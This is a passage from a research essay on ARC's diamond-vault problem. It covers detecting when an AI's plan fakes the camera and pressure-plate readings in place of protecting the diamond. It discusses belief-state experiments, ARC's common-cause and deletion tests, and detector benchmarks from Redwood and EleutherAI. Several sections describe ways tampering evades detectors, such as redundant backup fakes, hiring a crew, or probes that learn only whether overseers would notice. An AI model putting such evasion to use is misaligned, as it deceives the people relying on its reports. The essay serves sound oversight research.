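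The argument is weak when the correct forecast is the same in every case. If the lamp and all the photographs are equally bright, the predictor only has to work out that the video will show a diamond, which it can do without working out why.

The predictor in Christiano and colleagues' Bayes-net test case can't take this shortcut, but they acknowledge that a real predictor would be messier and might rely on simple heuristics or correlations.

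### A predictor that merges the two cases

The earlier toy predictor had a unit for the diamond and a unit for each fake. Another predictor could make the same forecasts with only two units, c for "the camera will look fine" and p for "the plate will look fine":

| Case | Separate units (d, t₁, t₂) | Merged units (c, p) | Forecast (camera, plate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
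| Perfect tampering | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Open theft | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Failed tampering | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both predictors are always right. In the merged predictor, the hidden units are identical for honest plans and perfect tampering, so the total variation distance between the two cases is 0. The proof about observations therefore also applies to c and p, and no probe or outlier detector that uses them can do better than chance.

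The weights may still show a difference. Suppose the diamond is safe whenever the plan locks the door, and c is 1 if the plan locks the door or lowers a photograph. An honest forecast depends on the connection from the lock command to c, while a forecast of tampering depends on the connection from the photograph command. A method like Keenan and colleagues' could detect this difference. However, an honest plan that used a different lock would also depend on a different connection, so it might look just as unusual.

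The search can still choose a plan that loses the diamond even if the merged predictor contains no information about the tampering and so leaves none unreported. The Alignment Research Center therefore warns against taking comfort in the absence of hidden information.

Ramana Kumar raised another problem with the word "know" in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's proposal to check whether the usual explanation applies. He objected that the proposal was unfalsifiable because it seemed to define "the predictor knows the diamond is gone" as "the usual explanation fails", which would rule out any counterexample. Christiano replied that people can judge intuitively whether a model knows something and then look for cases where the method disagrees. They can also look for a trained model that carries out a complex tampering plan while every explanation of its normal behaviour still applies.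 The second search seems the better test, because such a model would be a counterexample whatever "know" means.

### What an optimal predictor has to remember

Computational mechanics is a theory of how much a predictor must remember about the past to forecast the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories h and h′ in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

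P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

Shalizi and Crutchfield call each group of histories a causal state, and prove that knowing the causal state is as good for forecasting as knowing the whole history. Any other grouping that forecasts equally well can split causal states into smaller groups, but it can't combine them (except for histories that have zero probability). Causal states also need the least memory, measured by the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of cases.

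Their theorems cover sequences whose statistics don't change over time, but the reasoning also applies to the vault if the plan counts as part of the history. Suppose 70 per cent of cases are honest, and perfect tampering, open theft and failed tampering each make up 10 per cent. Remembering which of the four has occurred takes 1.36 bits on average. If honest cases and perfect tampering lead to the same readings indefinitely, merging them reduces this to 0.92 bits with no loss of accuracy, so a minimal optimal predictor merges them.

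A trained network may keep distinctions it doesn't need for prediction. Rewarding accurate forecasts doesn't by itself penalise them, and the theorem allows an optimal predictor to keep them. The theorem also concerns what a predictor has to retain, which may be much less than what it has to compute. To forecast the video from thousands of motor commands, a network may first have to compute where the diamond goes. A detector might then find the difference in the middle layers even if it is gone by the last layer.

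### What trained networks keep

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested what networks keep by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol at each move. Someone who sees only the symbols can calculate a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If η is the list of these probabilities and T(x) is a table of the chances of emitting x while moving from one state to another, the belief after seeing x is

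η′ = η T(x) / (the sum of the entries of η T(x))

One of the paper's examples is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. If an observer joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1, the next digit must be the random one. If the observer sees 1 then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit is 0 half the time in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A predictor that remembered only its forecast for the next digit would therefore lose information it needs to predict the one after.

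Shai and colleagues found that transformers can distinguish belief states even when they give the same forecast for the next symbol. In another process, two random bits come first and the third is 1 if they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-symbol forecast. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but not distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31).

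No single layer held a good representation of these beliefs, though. Shai and colleagues recovered them only by combining the activations of all layers, so a detector that reads one layer could miss a difference that the network has kept. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly but does not represent beliefs linearly. A linear (weighted-sum) probe could fail on such a network.

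*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* describes the work of Shai and colleagues as showing that transformers which minimise next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the entire future. Shai and colleagues themselves call this a hypothesis that their results support. A theorem implies the claim for recurrent networks, which store all their information about earlier symbols in one state, but a transformer can access the earlier symbols again at each step.

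Large language models show similar behaviour on sequences that appear only in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models from four families. Linear probes recovered the belief states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two families, the activations held more information about beliefs than next-symbol probabilities could explain. In a third family, this was clear for only about half of the versions. In the fourth, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are equivalent, so a linear probe can't separate them.

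Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief, and the models' forecasts moved towards that belief, which suggests that the models use the representation. It is unclear whether the part of the representation that carries information beyond the next symbol affects later forecasts. There is less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports only one group of features for which both prediction and intervention support a belief-state interpretation.

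The hidden states in these experiments all eventually affect the symbols, so none of the experiments tests the case that matters most for perfect tampering, a difference that never affects the observations. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect a transformer to learn beliefs about the states of a minimal one. If a real diamond and a fake lead to the same readings forever, the minimal model has a single state for both. The results are therefore good evidence that networks keep differences that affect later readings, but not that they keep differences that never do.

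Networks may also merge cases that an optimal predictor would keep apart. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five types of sequence model on the moves of Othello games. Two different boards can allow the same next moves but lead to different moves later, so a predictor needs to track the board. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the models on a few examples, and checked how they labelled other boards. All five types labelled different boards more similarly when those boards had the same legal moves.

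In another test, a model fine-tuned to output the board itself often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

These tests measure what a model relies on when it learns a new task, not what a probe can find, so the activations may still contain the full board. But the tests suggest that a reporter trained on a few examples to say whether the diamond is safe might instead learn to say whether the sensors will look fine.

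### What makes a predictor keep the difference

Whether the training data includes failed tampering affects what the predictor learns. If the data contained only honest cases, perfect tampering and open theft, a single unit for "everything will look fine" would be enough to predict the observations. Cases where a plan fools the camera but not the plate rule out that single-unit predictor, but the predictor with c and p still gets them right.

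Failed tampering helps more when the failure depends on how the tampering was done. Suppose photographs sometimes slip off the lens when a motor shakes the wall. To forecast this, the predictor has to infer that a photograph is there. It may well make the same inference when the photograph is glued in place, although that forecast doesn't require it.

Having many sensors also helps, because the predictor can reuse its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working out the diamond's fate takes 1,000 steps and checking whether a plan fakes a particular sensor takes 10. With 50 sensors, a predictor that works out the diamond's fate once needs 1,000 + 50 × 10 = 1,500 steps, while one that starts again for each sensor needs 50 × 1,010 = 50,500. Training doesn't always find the shortest method, but a network of limited size may have no room for the longer one.

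Later readings can also force the predictor to keep the difference. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that two histories may give the same forecasts for the next L steps and different ones after that. A predictor that forecasts only L steps can merge them without losing accuracy. So if a fake lasts an hour, a predictor trained on one-hour videos can treat the fake and the real thing alike, while one trained on whole days can't.

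An owner with a forecast for the whole day could watch it to the end and see the fake fail. The internals are more useful if the predictor learned from whole days but forecasts only the first hour of each candidate plan to save computing time. They might then reveal the tampering before any forecast reading does. This doesn't help if the fake never fails.

Developers can also give the predictor extra things to forecast. The Alignment Research Center says that predictors in its grid-world and Game of Life examples would probably need extra targets, such as the actual state of the grid, to learn how those worlds work. It imagines these targets in a form that people can't understand, because otherwise the owner could look up whether the diamond is there.

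Suppose the predictor in the toy example has a third output, which must match a measurement that depends on d. Honest plans and perfect tampering then require different forecasts, so c and p are no longer enough to predict every output. The developer must be able to take this measurement during training, and the tampering must not fake it too. If a plan fakes all three measurements, the predictor can again merge it with the honest cases.

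### The Fermat test and the number 561

Even if the predictor's internals preserve the difference, a detector may be unable to locate it. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of the Fermat test, which is passed by every prime but also by Carmichael numbers such as 561.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every base if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself. For 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, it is a coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

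For base 2, the test amounts to checking that 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. Since 560 = 35 × 16, one way to do this is to start from 2³⁵ and square four times, keeping only the remainder at each step:

| Power of 2 | Remainder after dividing by 561 |
| --- | --- |
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The result is 1, as it would be for a prime, but the intermediate remainder of 67 proves that 561 is not prime. If x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so for a prime n the remainder x could only be 1 or n − 1. Here x is 67, which is neither 1 nor 560. The Rabin–Miller test looks for remainders like this.

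A remainder of 67 is not odd in itself, so a detector based only on which remainders are typical for primes would have no basis for flagging it. The detector would have to check how 67 relates to 561 and to the 1 that follows, and it is hard to work out that this is the check to make.

Whether the telltale 67 appears also depends on the method of calculation. Since 560 = 512 + 32 + 16, another common method squares 2 repeatedly and then multiplies 2¹⁶, 2³² and 2⁵¹² together. It gets the same result, but 67 never appears. Similarly, two predictors could make identical forecasts even though a sign of tampering is easy to read in one and absent from the corresponding place in the other.

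The Alignment Research Center worries that training could find something like the Fermat test but not a better test, because better tests are more complex and might be much harder to learn. The center hopes for a way to specify a stronger test as a small change to the Fermat test, using fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test needs.

The AKS test seems the most promising candidate. It replaces the number a in the Fermat test with a + X, where X is an algebraic symbol, and checks whether (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ when the coefficients are reduced modulo n. This is true for every prime n. To keep the calculation short, the test sets Xʳ = 1 for some small r, and composite numbers still fail with high probability. Christiano finds it plausible that someone could describe such a change compactly, but that wouldn't guarantee that training finds the stronger test as easily as the weaker one.

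### The conjecture about distinct mechanisms

The center's main hope was that this problem never arises, because whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same output, some efficient method can identify which one did. Christiano knew of no clear counterexample, though primality came closest to being one.

Another of his examples, in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, uses the determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. With rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the determinant is 4 − 4 = 0, because the two products cancel. With rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), it is also 0, but because both products contain a zero. Replacing each non-zero entry with a random number distinguishes the two cases, because the first determinant will almost certainly stop being 0, while the second will stay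 0. The same method works for large grids, where listing all the products would take far too long.

A method can exist and still be hard to find. Suppose a program outputs 1 if either of two conditions is true, and someone rewrites it to hide which condition was responsible. Undoing the rewriting would reveal the condition, but finding a way to do so from the program alone may be very hard. Christiano therefore also considers a stronger conjecture, that describing the method never takes much more information than describing the program. The example is consistent with this conjecture because the rewritten program has to contain the secret key for undoing the rewriting.

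In the Alignment Research Center's discussion of the conjecture, Christiano guesses that there is about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He counts it in the conjecture's favour that it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a program's output without being detectable. But a claim about every possible program would have consequences throughout mathematics, and he has seen nothing like it before. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, because they are hard to look for until someone defines "distinct mechanisms" precisely. His assessment seems fair, and it makes the conjecture a poor basis for trusting a detector.

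The vault may be safe even if the conjecture is false, because tampering may have other features that help. Christiano suggests that primality is a special case, since being prime is more like a raw fact with little internal structure. A predictor with a detailed mechanical understanding of cameras and diamonds might not be able to confuse a real diamond with a fake in the same way. Developers would then need evidence that their predictor has such an understanding. Among other things, Christiano suggests monitoring how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is really happening, so that developers notice if it gets harder.

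## Telling tampering from honest plans that are merely unusual

If a predictor processes tampering in an unusual way, it may process a clever new defence of the diamond in an unusual way too. A detector that only checks whether the processing is unusual will then flag both.

The Alignment Research Center describes three routes to a forecast that shows a safe diamond:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries to steal it, but a clever defence stops them.
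- Someone steals it and fakes the sensors.

Suppose nobody attempts a robbery in any trusted case. A successful defence and tampering are then equally new. Under the ε rule, a detector may disregard mechanisms that together explain no more than a share ε of the trusted pattern. Say quiet nights explain 99.9 per cent of it, and the small probabilities the predictor gives to a successful defence and to tampering explain 0.05 per cent each. Any ε large enough to leave out tampering is also large enough to leave out the defence.

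A detector that rejects every new plan is useless when a thief is on the way and every honest plan that works is new. In the earlier example of thirty tampering plans and three honest ones, it would reject all thirty-three.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose objections ARC recommends to its readers, gives a more extreme case. A robber builds a swarm of microscopic robots to carry off the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. No trusted case contains anything similar. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" so that it includes this defence but excludes a faked camera.

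Matolcsi feared that a detector would raise an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. His colleagues agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but expected them to be rare. Matolcsi also wondered whether the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm to test.

Adding stopped robberies to the trusted set would help, but only with defences simple enough for people to check.

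Another approach defines anomalies by comparison with a slow but trusted AI. A faster AI's answer is anomalous if the trusted AI would have answered differently, regardless of how unusual the situation is. The detector has to judge this without waiting for the slow AI's answer. Matolcsi says ARC often assumed this easier setting, but he doubts it helps much. Suppose the fast AI is a strong chess program and the slow one works through every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the activations of one to the steps of the other.

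The Alignment Research Center thinks a detector that flags every new mechanism would still be useful. If developers worry that a model behaved well in training but will act against them later, flagging unfamiliar situations for people to examine may be enough. For the vault, though, the center says the method has to work in unfamiliar situations.

Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, objected that people typically want an AI to do something new. A drug for a previously incurable cancer can't work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied on the AI Alignment Forum that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. The AI may use any method to keep the patient healthy, as long as the patient's health then produces the camera image in the usual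 way.

### Finding the common cause of two sensors

To apply this idea to the vault, a detector has to locate "the diamond is safe" in the chain of causes. One camera isn't enough for this, because the chain runs from the lock to the diamond to the light to the lens, and nothing in it marks the diamond as the link that matters.

On a quiet night or after a successful defence, the causal chain passes through "the diamond is safe" and then splits towards the camera and the pressure plate. When a robber fakes both readings, the chain reaches each sensor without passing through "the diamond is safe".

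It would be too simple to look for any common cause, because faked readings have one too, namely the robber. The Alignment Research Center's test therefore looks at what makes the sensors agree in trusted cases. It measures agreement by the covariance:

Cov(camera, plate) = P(both show a diamond) − P(camera does) × P(plate does)

In the toy predictor, d is 1 if the diamond is safe, and t₁ and t₂ are 1 if the plan fakes the camera and the plate, respectively. When 90 per cent of trusted cases are honest and the rest are open thefts, the covariance between the camera and plate readings is 0.09. This equals the variance of d, 0.9 × 0.1, so variation in the diamond's safety explains all of the agreement between the two readings.

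Now suppose the predictor treats 0.1 per cent of the trusted pattern as tampering, making the shares 89.9 per cent honest, 0.1 per cent tampering and 10 per cent open theft. The covariance is still 0.09. The variance of d is 0.899 × 0.101, or about 0.0908, while the variance of tampering is only about 0.001. An explanation that leaves out tampering is therefore wrong by less than 1 per cent, but one that leaves out d misses nearly everything.

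For a new case, the detector considers every explanation that meets two conditions:

- It explains at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the sensors in the trusted set.
- It explains why the camera looks right in the new case, and why the plate does, each taken alone.

From these explanations, the detector picks the one that accounts for the least of the agreement in the new case. If even that one explains the agreement, the detector raises no alarm.

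| Route | Links needed to explain each reading alone | Does the agreement have to follow? | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No theft attempted | No theft → diamond safe → each sensor | Yes | No |
| Theft stopped | Defence → diamond safe → each sensor | Yes | No |
| Sensors faked | Robber → camera; robber → plate | No | Yes |

The second condition keeps the new defence from being flagged as tampering. Under the simpler ε rule, an explanation could leave out "defence → diamond safe", and the forecast would count as unexplained. The second condition forces the explanation to keep that link, because nothing else explains why the camera looks right. The explanation also has to keep the link from the variance of d to the covariance, because the trusted cases depend on it. The agreement follows from these two links.

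When the robber fakes the sensors, an explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor but leave out the robber's contribution to their covariance, which is hardly needed to explain the trusted cases. This only makes sense if the explanation treats averages and covariances separately, as in the layer-by-layer method of Wu and colleagues. The center considered the test plausible for simple explanations of this kind, but mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

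The trusted set must also include some open thefts. If the diamond is safe in every trusted case, d never varies, so the covariance is 0 and there is no agreement to explain.

A glass copy of the right weight seems likely to pass. Both sensors then respond to one object on the pedestal, as they do in an honest case, so the fake enters the usual causal chain before it splits toward the two sensors. A hardness gauge could expose the copy, because the robber would have to fake that reading separately. The center uses two sensors only as the simplest example and expects a much richer set of relationships in the real world.

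### Deleting part of the plan

ARC later considered a test that relies on tampering being fragile. Matolcsi, who thinks the common-cause test was a precursor to this one, explains that half-finished tampering can leave the sensors with contradictory readings. A half-finished honest plan may lose the diamond, but the sensors will then all show that it is gone.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond unless the plan locks the door. The honest plan locks the door, while the tampering plan leaves it open, lowers a photograph in front of the camera and puts a weight on the plate.

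| Plan | Change | (d, t₁, t₂) | Forecast (camera, plate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Set t₁ to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Honest | Delete the lock | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tampering | Delete the photograph, so t₁ is 0 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Tampering | Delete the weight, so t₂ is 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The detector raises an alarm if any shortened plan leads to a forecast in which the sensors disagree. The proof about observations doesn't rule out this approach, because the detector sees forecasts for altered plans as well as for the original.

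The deletion test even works on the merged predictor, whose two units record only that the camera and the plate will look fine. Deleting the photograph from the plan switches off the camera's unit and leaves the plate's unit on. The test therefore doesn't require the predictor's internals to distinguish a safe diamond from a fake, as long as its forecasts for the altered plans are accurate. Those forecasts may be less accurate than usual if partly deleted plans look nothing like the ones in training.

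Deleting sentences from a plan is easy if the plan is in English, but it is less clear what to delete if an AI writes its plans in a code only it can read. Matolcsi expects that even crude deletions might expose some tampering. He also thinks adding noise to an AI's activations and looking for signs of deception is very promising.

He objects that ARC had not worked out a principled way to do this, and that the idea was only weakly linked to its work on explanations. It looked to him like something ARC added after realising that its original proposal fails in unfamiliar situations. He acknowledges that he may have misunderstood the idea.

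#### Too many combinations

A plan with 30 actions has 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. Checking them all at a thousand forecasts per second would take about twelve days. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this and expects some efficient search to be possible.

For example, deleting one action at a time takes only 30 forecasts and catches the tampering plan in the table. It would miss a plan that lowers two photographs and places two weights, because each fake has a backup. Deleting every pair of actions takes another 435 forecasts and would catch that plan, but not one with two backups for each fake. If the owner's search discards whatever fails the test, the search will tend to end on tampering plans with enough backups to pass.

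#### Tampering by someone else

Suppose the AI hires a crew to fake both sensors. Hiring the crew is then the only tampering action in the plan, and the forecast with it is (1, 1). If that action is removed, nobody fakes anything and the forecast is (0, 0), the same as for an honest plan without its lock. The sensors agree in both forecasts, so the test doesn't detect the tampering. An AI that builds another AI to do the tampering would escape detection in the same way.

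The reply, as Matolcsi understands it, is to delete parts of the explanation for the forecast instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include "the crew will fake the camera" and "the crew will fake the plate", and deleting either makes the sensors disagree again. In the toy predictor, this means setting t₁ to 0 by hand and leaving t₂ at 1.

But this version of the test depends on the predictor's internals. The merged predictor has no t₁. Switching off its camera unit gives (0, 1) for both honest and tampering plans, so the detector would flag both.

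Matolcsi says he never understood how deleting parts of an explanation was supposed to work. For instance, an honest defence succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he doesn't know whether deleting that fact would make the forecast incoherent. The toy predictor has the same problem, since deleting "light from the diamond reaches the camera" turns an honest forecast into (0, 1).

One possible rule, in the spirit of the common-cause test, is to delete only the parts of the explanation that the trusted cases don't need. The trusted cases need both gravity and light, so the detector would keep them. The rule still can't be applied unless the explanation is divided into suitable parts. If the explanation is only that the crew does whatever the AI hired it to do, it covers both sensors at once and doesn't distinguish guarding the diamond from faking the readings.

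#### A robber who also tampers

An honest plan can fail the deletion test too. Suppose a robber intends to take the diamond and fake both sensors. The vault's plan locks the door, shields the camera and shields the plate. If the detector deletes the lock and the plate's shield, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the plate, while the camera correctly shows an empty pedestal. The forecast is (0, 1), the same as for the tampering plan without its photograph.

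Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Deleting only one action at a time would avoid flagging the honest plan in this example. Without the lock, both shields still work and the forecast is (0, 0). Without one of the shields, the diamond is still there and the forecast is (1, 1). But deleting one action at a time misses tampering plans with backups, and deleting pairs of actions to catch those would flag the honest plan again.

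### ARC's work since the objections

Matolcsi was describing ARC's plans as he knew them when he left in January 2025. In ARC's 2026 account of its agenda, one of its researchers notes that Matolcsi's posts predate much of what ARC now considers central. But the account contains no new way to tell tampering from honest but unusual plans, and several of ARC's posts since Matolcsi's are about its estimates for random networks.

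Christiano still expects good explanations to help in unfamiliar situations, arguing in *Returning to ARC* that someone who understood why a model's predictions are good in training could predict when they will get worse under new conditions. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and separating what a model has learned about its environment from the workings of the model itself.

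## Testing detectors that read the predictor's internals

Nobody can yet run a test that depends on ARC's explanations, but researchers have tested simpler detectors, which look for unusual activations or for outputs that depend on unusual weights. The detectors' scores range from chance to perfect. Each score has to be interpreted in light of the information the detector had during the test.

### What a fair test needs

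Honest and tampered test cases should have matching observations. Otherwise a detector can score well by picking up differences that perfect tampering would remove. An easy way to match them is to take a few yes-or-no measurements in every case and keep only the cases where all of them come out positive. The recorded observations are then identical in the remaining cases, although the predictor may have forecast them more confidently in some cases than in others.

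The tester has to know which cases involve tampering to compute a score, but nobody should use this knowledge to train or choose the detector. This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose someone tries 20 useless detectors on 100 honest and 100 tampered cases. Each AUROC will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 by chance. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.58 on average.

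The test also needs a trusted set that differs from the honest test cases about as much as it would in practice. If the trusted and test plans are equally simple, the test omits the honest but unfamiliar plans that cause false alarms.

A detector that reads only the observations or the forecast should score about 0.5, which confirms that these match between tampered and untampered cases. Comparing a detector that reads the internals with one that reads only the input shows what the internals add. If the input-only detector does just as well from the plan, detection doesn't require the predictor's activations. Training a probe on the true labels also helps, because if that probe fails, the internals may not contain the difference in a readable form.

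Finally, a test should report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate as well as the AUROC. Suppose one detector scores 80 per cent of tampered cases above every honest case and can't tell the other 20 per cent from honest ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and with 1 per cent false alarms it catches about 80 per cent of tampering. Suppose a second detector scores every tampered case above 90 per cent of honest cases but below the other 10 per cent, which are plans that look very strange. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it catches nothing unless the owner accepts a false-alarm rate above 10 per cent.

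### Real and faked measurements in four text datasets

Roger and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the first experiments of this kind in 2023. They built four datasets, each with several measurements per case, and trained a language model to predict those measurements from text. One of these, the diamond dataset, is the miniature vault in Python.

| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Measurements | Predictor |
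| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault after the code runs? | Three print statements | Codegen, 350 million weights |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | An auditor's look at the bank's website, call to the bank and review of transactions | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Three properties of an edited version of the text | MPT, 7 billion |
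| Functions | Is a program correct? | Its results on 5 to 10 test cases | Codegen, 2 billion |

In the functions dataset, for example, a program that should add two numbers instead doubles the first one, but it still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. In the text dataset, meeting the last condition triggers three edits, such as adding a reference to a film, and the measurements check for edits of this kind. Other conditions can trigger similar edits, so the measurements can be positive even when the last condition isn't met.

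The stories have no real outcome, since GPT-4 wrote them, predicted what the auditor would find and judged whether the money was really in the account. Some are still useful hard cases because the AI earns its profit by hacking or forgery, and a detector that flags anything that sounds criminal would raise false alarms on them.

In all four datasets, a detector has to rank cases in which every measurement is positive, so the recorded observations are the same in each. Roger and colleagues did not train the detectors on the true labels for untrusted cases, but they did use those labels to choose which techniques to present in the main paper. The trusted cases, such as functions of at most four lines or stories in very plain English, are simpler than the rest.

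They also ran two baselines close to those a fair test needs. One trains a fresh copy of the language model on the trusted cases, so it uses the input but not the predictor's internals. The other ranks cases by how confidently the predictor forecasts that all the measurements will be positive, so it uses only the forecast.

#### The techniques

The most successful technique overall trains a probe on the predictor's activations to separate trusted cases from failed tampering, where the measurements disagree. The hope is that the probe will also react when every measurement has been faked. This could work in the toy predictor with separate units for each fake. Trusted cases have t₁ = t₂ = 0, failed tampering switches on one of the two, and perfect tampering switches on both, so a probe that adds them would give perfect tampering the highest score. The technique would fail in the merged predictor,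 where perfect tampering and honest cases have the same hidden state.

A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positive cases from all untrusted positive cases, both real and faked. Detecting tampering isn't enough to separate them perfectly, because some untrusted cases are real, but the probe may be more confident that the fakes are untrusted if they are stranger than the real ones.

Another technique removes the direction in the activations that distinguishes positive from negative cases in the untrusted set, then trains a probe on the trusted cases. This is meant to stop the probe from simply learning whether the measurements will look good.

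Exclusion fine-tuning changes the predictor itself. The model predicts each measurement separately and also predicts whether all of them will be positive. Roger and colleagues trained this joint prediction without the untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive. They hoped it would then rely on the diamond and never learn to use signs of tampering.

#### The scores

On the diamond dataset, the probe trained on failed tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four techniques beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how the techniques compared with a probe trained on the true labels, writing in one passage that none came close and in another that four did. They also doubt their explanation for exclusion fine-tuning, because leaving out half of the procedure gave a similar score of 0.90.

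A user without labels can choose a threshold by fitting two bell curves to the scores of the positive cases. In a test that aimed to miss 5 per cent of the fakes, the probe trained on failed tampering missed 3.8 per cent. The false-alarm rate depends on how the scores are distributed. If honest and tampered scores both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would have to reject about a third of honest cases to catch 95 per cent of the fakes. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would catch only about 41 per cent.

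The diamond test also left out some difficult honest cases, in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even if the diamond were gone. Roger and colleagues removed them because a detector could usefully flag either the loss of the diamond or tampering. Leaving them out is reasonable for training an AI not to tamper, but it makes the score less informative for an owner who faces a thief, since a plan may save the diamond after the thief has faked a sensor.

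Results on the other datasets were weaker:

- On the stories, the probe trained on failed tampering did best but was far from perfect. An ordinary probe trained on the trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes as more honest than real successes.
- On the text properties, the same technique beat the baselines but remained well short of the probe trained on true labels.
- On the functions, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

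The predictors for text properties and functions were also poor at forecasting the measurements, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.84. A detector's failure on them is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on a predictor that forecasts accurately. Roger and colleagues add that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in either dataset, so their best technique has less to learn from.

The probe trained on failed tampering stopped working on a variant of the stories that adds a passage stating whether the auditor's checks will disagree and whether the auditor will see signs of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned to predict whether an overseer would find evidence of tampering, rather than whether tampering took place. The two differ when tampering succeeds completely. Training a whole model for the task, instead of a probe on the predictor, raised the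 AUROC to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions, but a developer without true labels wouldn't know that the probe needed replacing.

The experiments used fixed datasets, and people designed the tampering by hand. Roger and colleagues wanted later work to train an AI with an incentive to tamper and evade detection. The next experiments instead kept the division into trusted and harder cases but replaced tampering with a faulty way of answering questions.

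### Language models that follow one of two rules

The research group EleutherAI created "quirky" models that answer correctly when a prompt names Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. For addition, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. The detector is trained only on Alice's easy questions and must then recognise Bob's answers among hard questions.

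The two people often give the same answer, just as an honest plan and a tampering plan can produce the same picture. For example, both would agree that 12 + 14 is not 50. Researchers can therefore use the models to test whether activations can reveal which rule produced an answer when the answer itself can't.

The group's first experiments, in 2023, gave an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone. In a 2024 update, EleutherAI used several names for each rule. The trusted questions used four Alice-like names, while the test used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so novelty alone no longer distinguished the Bob-like names.

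This made the task harder. With the Mistral 7B model, the best detector trained only on trusted cases averaged 0.87, while the best detector that could also study the unlabelled test cases as a group averaged 0.94. Studying the group helps because Bob has a single faulty rule, so his cases resemble one another. EleutherAI warns that this advantage might disappear if there were many kinds of anomaly with few examples of each.

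*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, extended the experiments to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, in 2025. The best average for a detector trained only on trusted cases was 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table gives the average and best AUROC across detectors for two arithmetic tasks, a task about the populations of cities and a task about the sentiment of a text:

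| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

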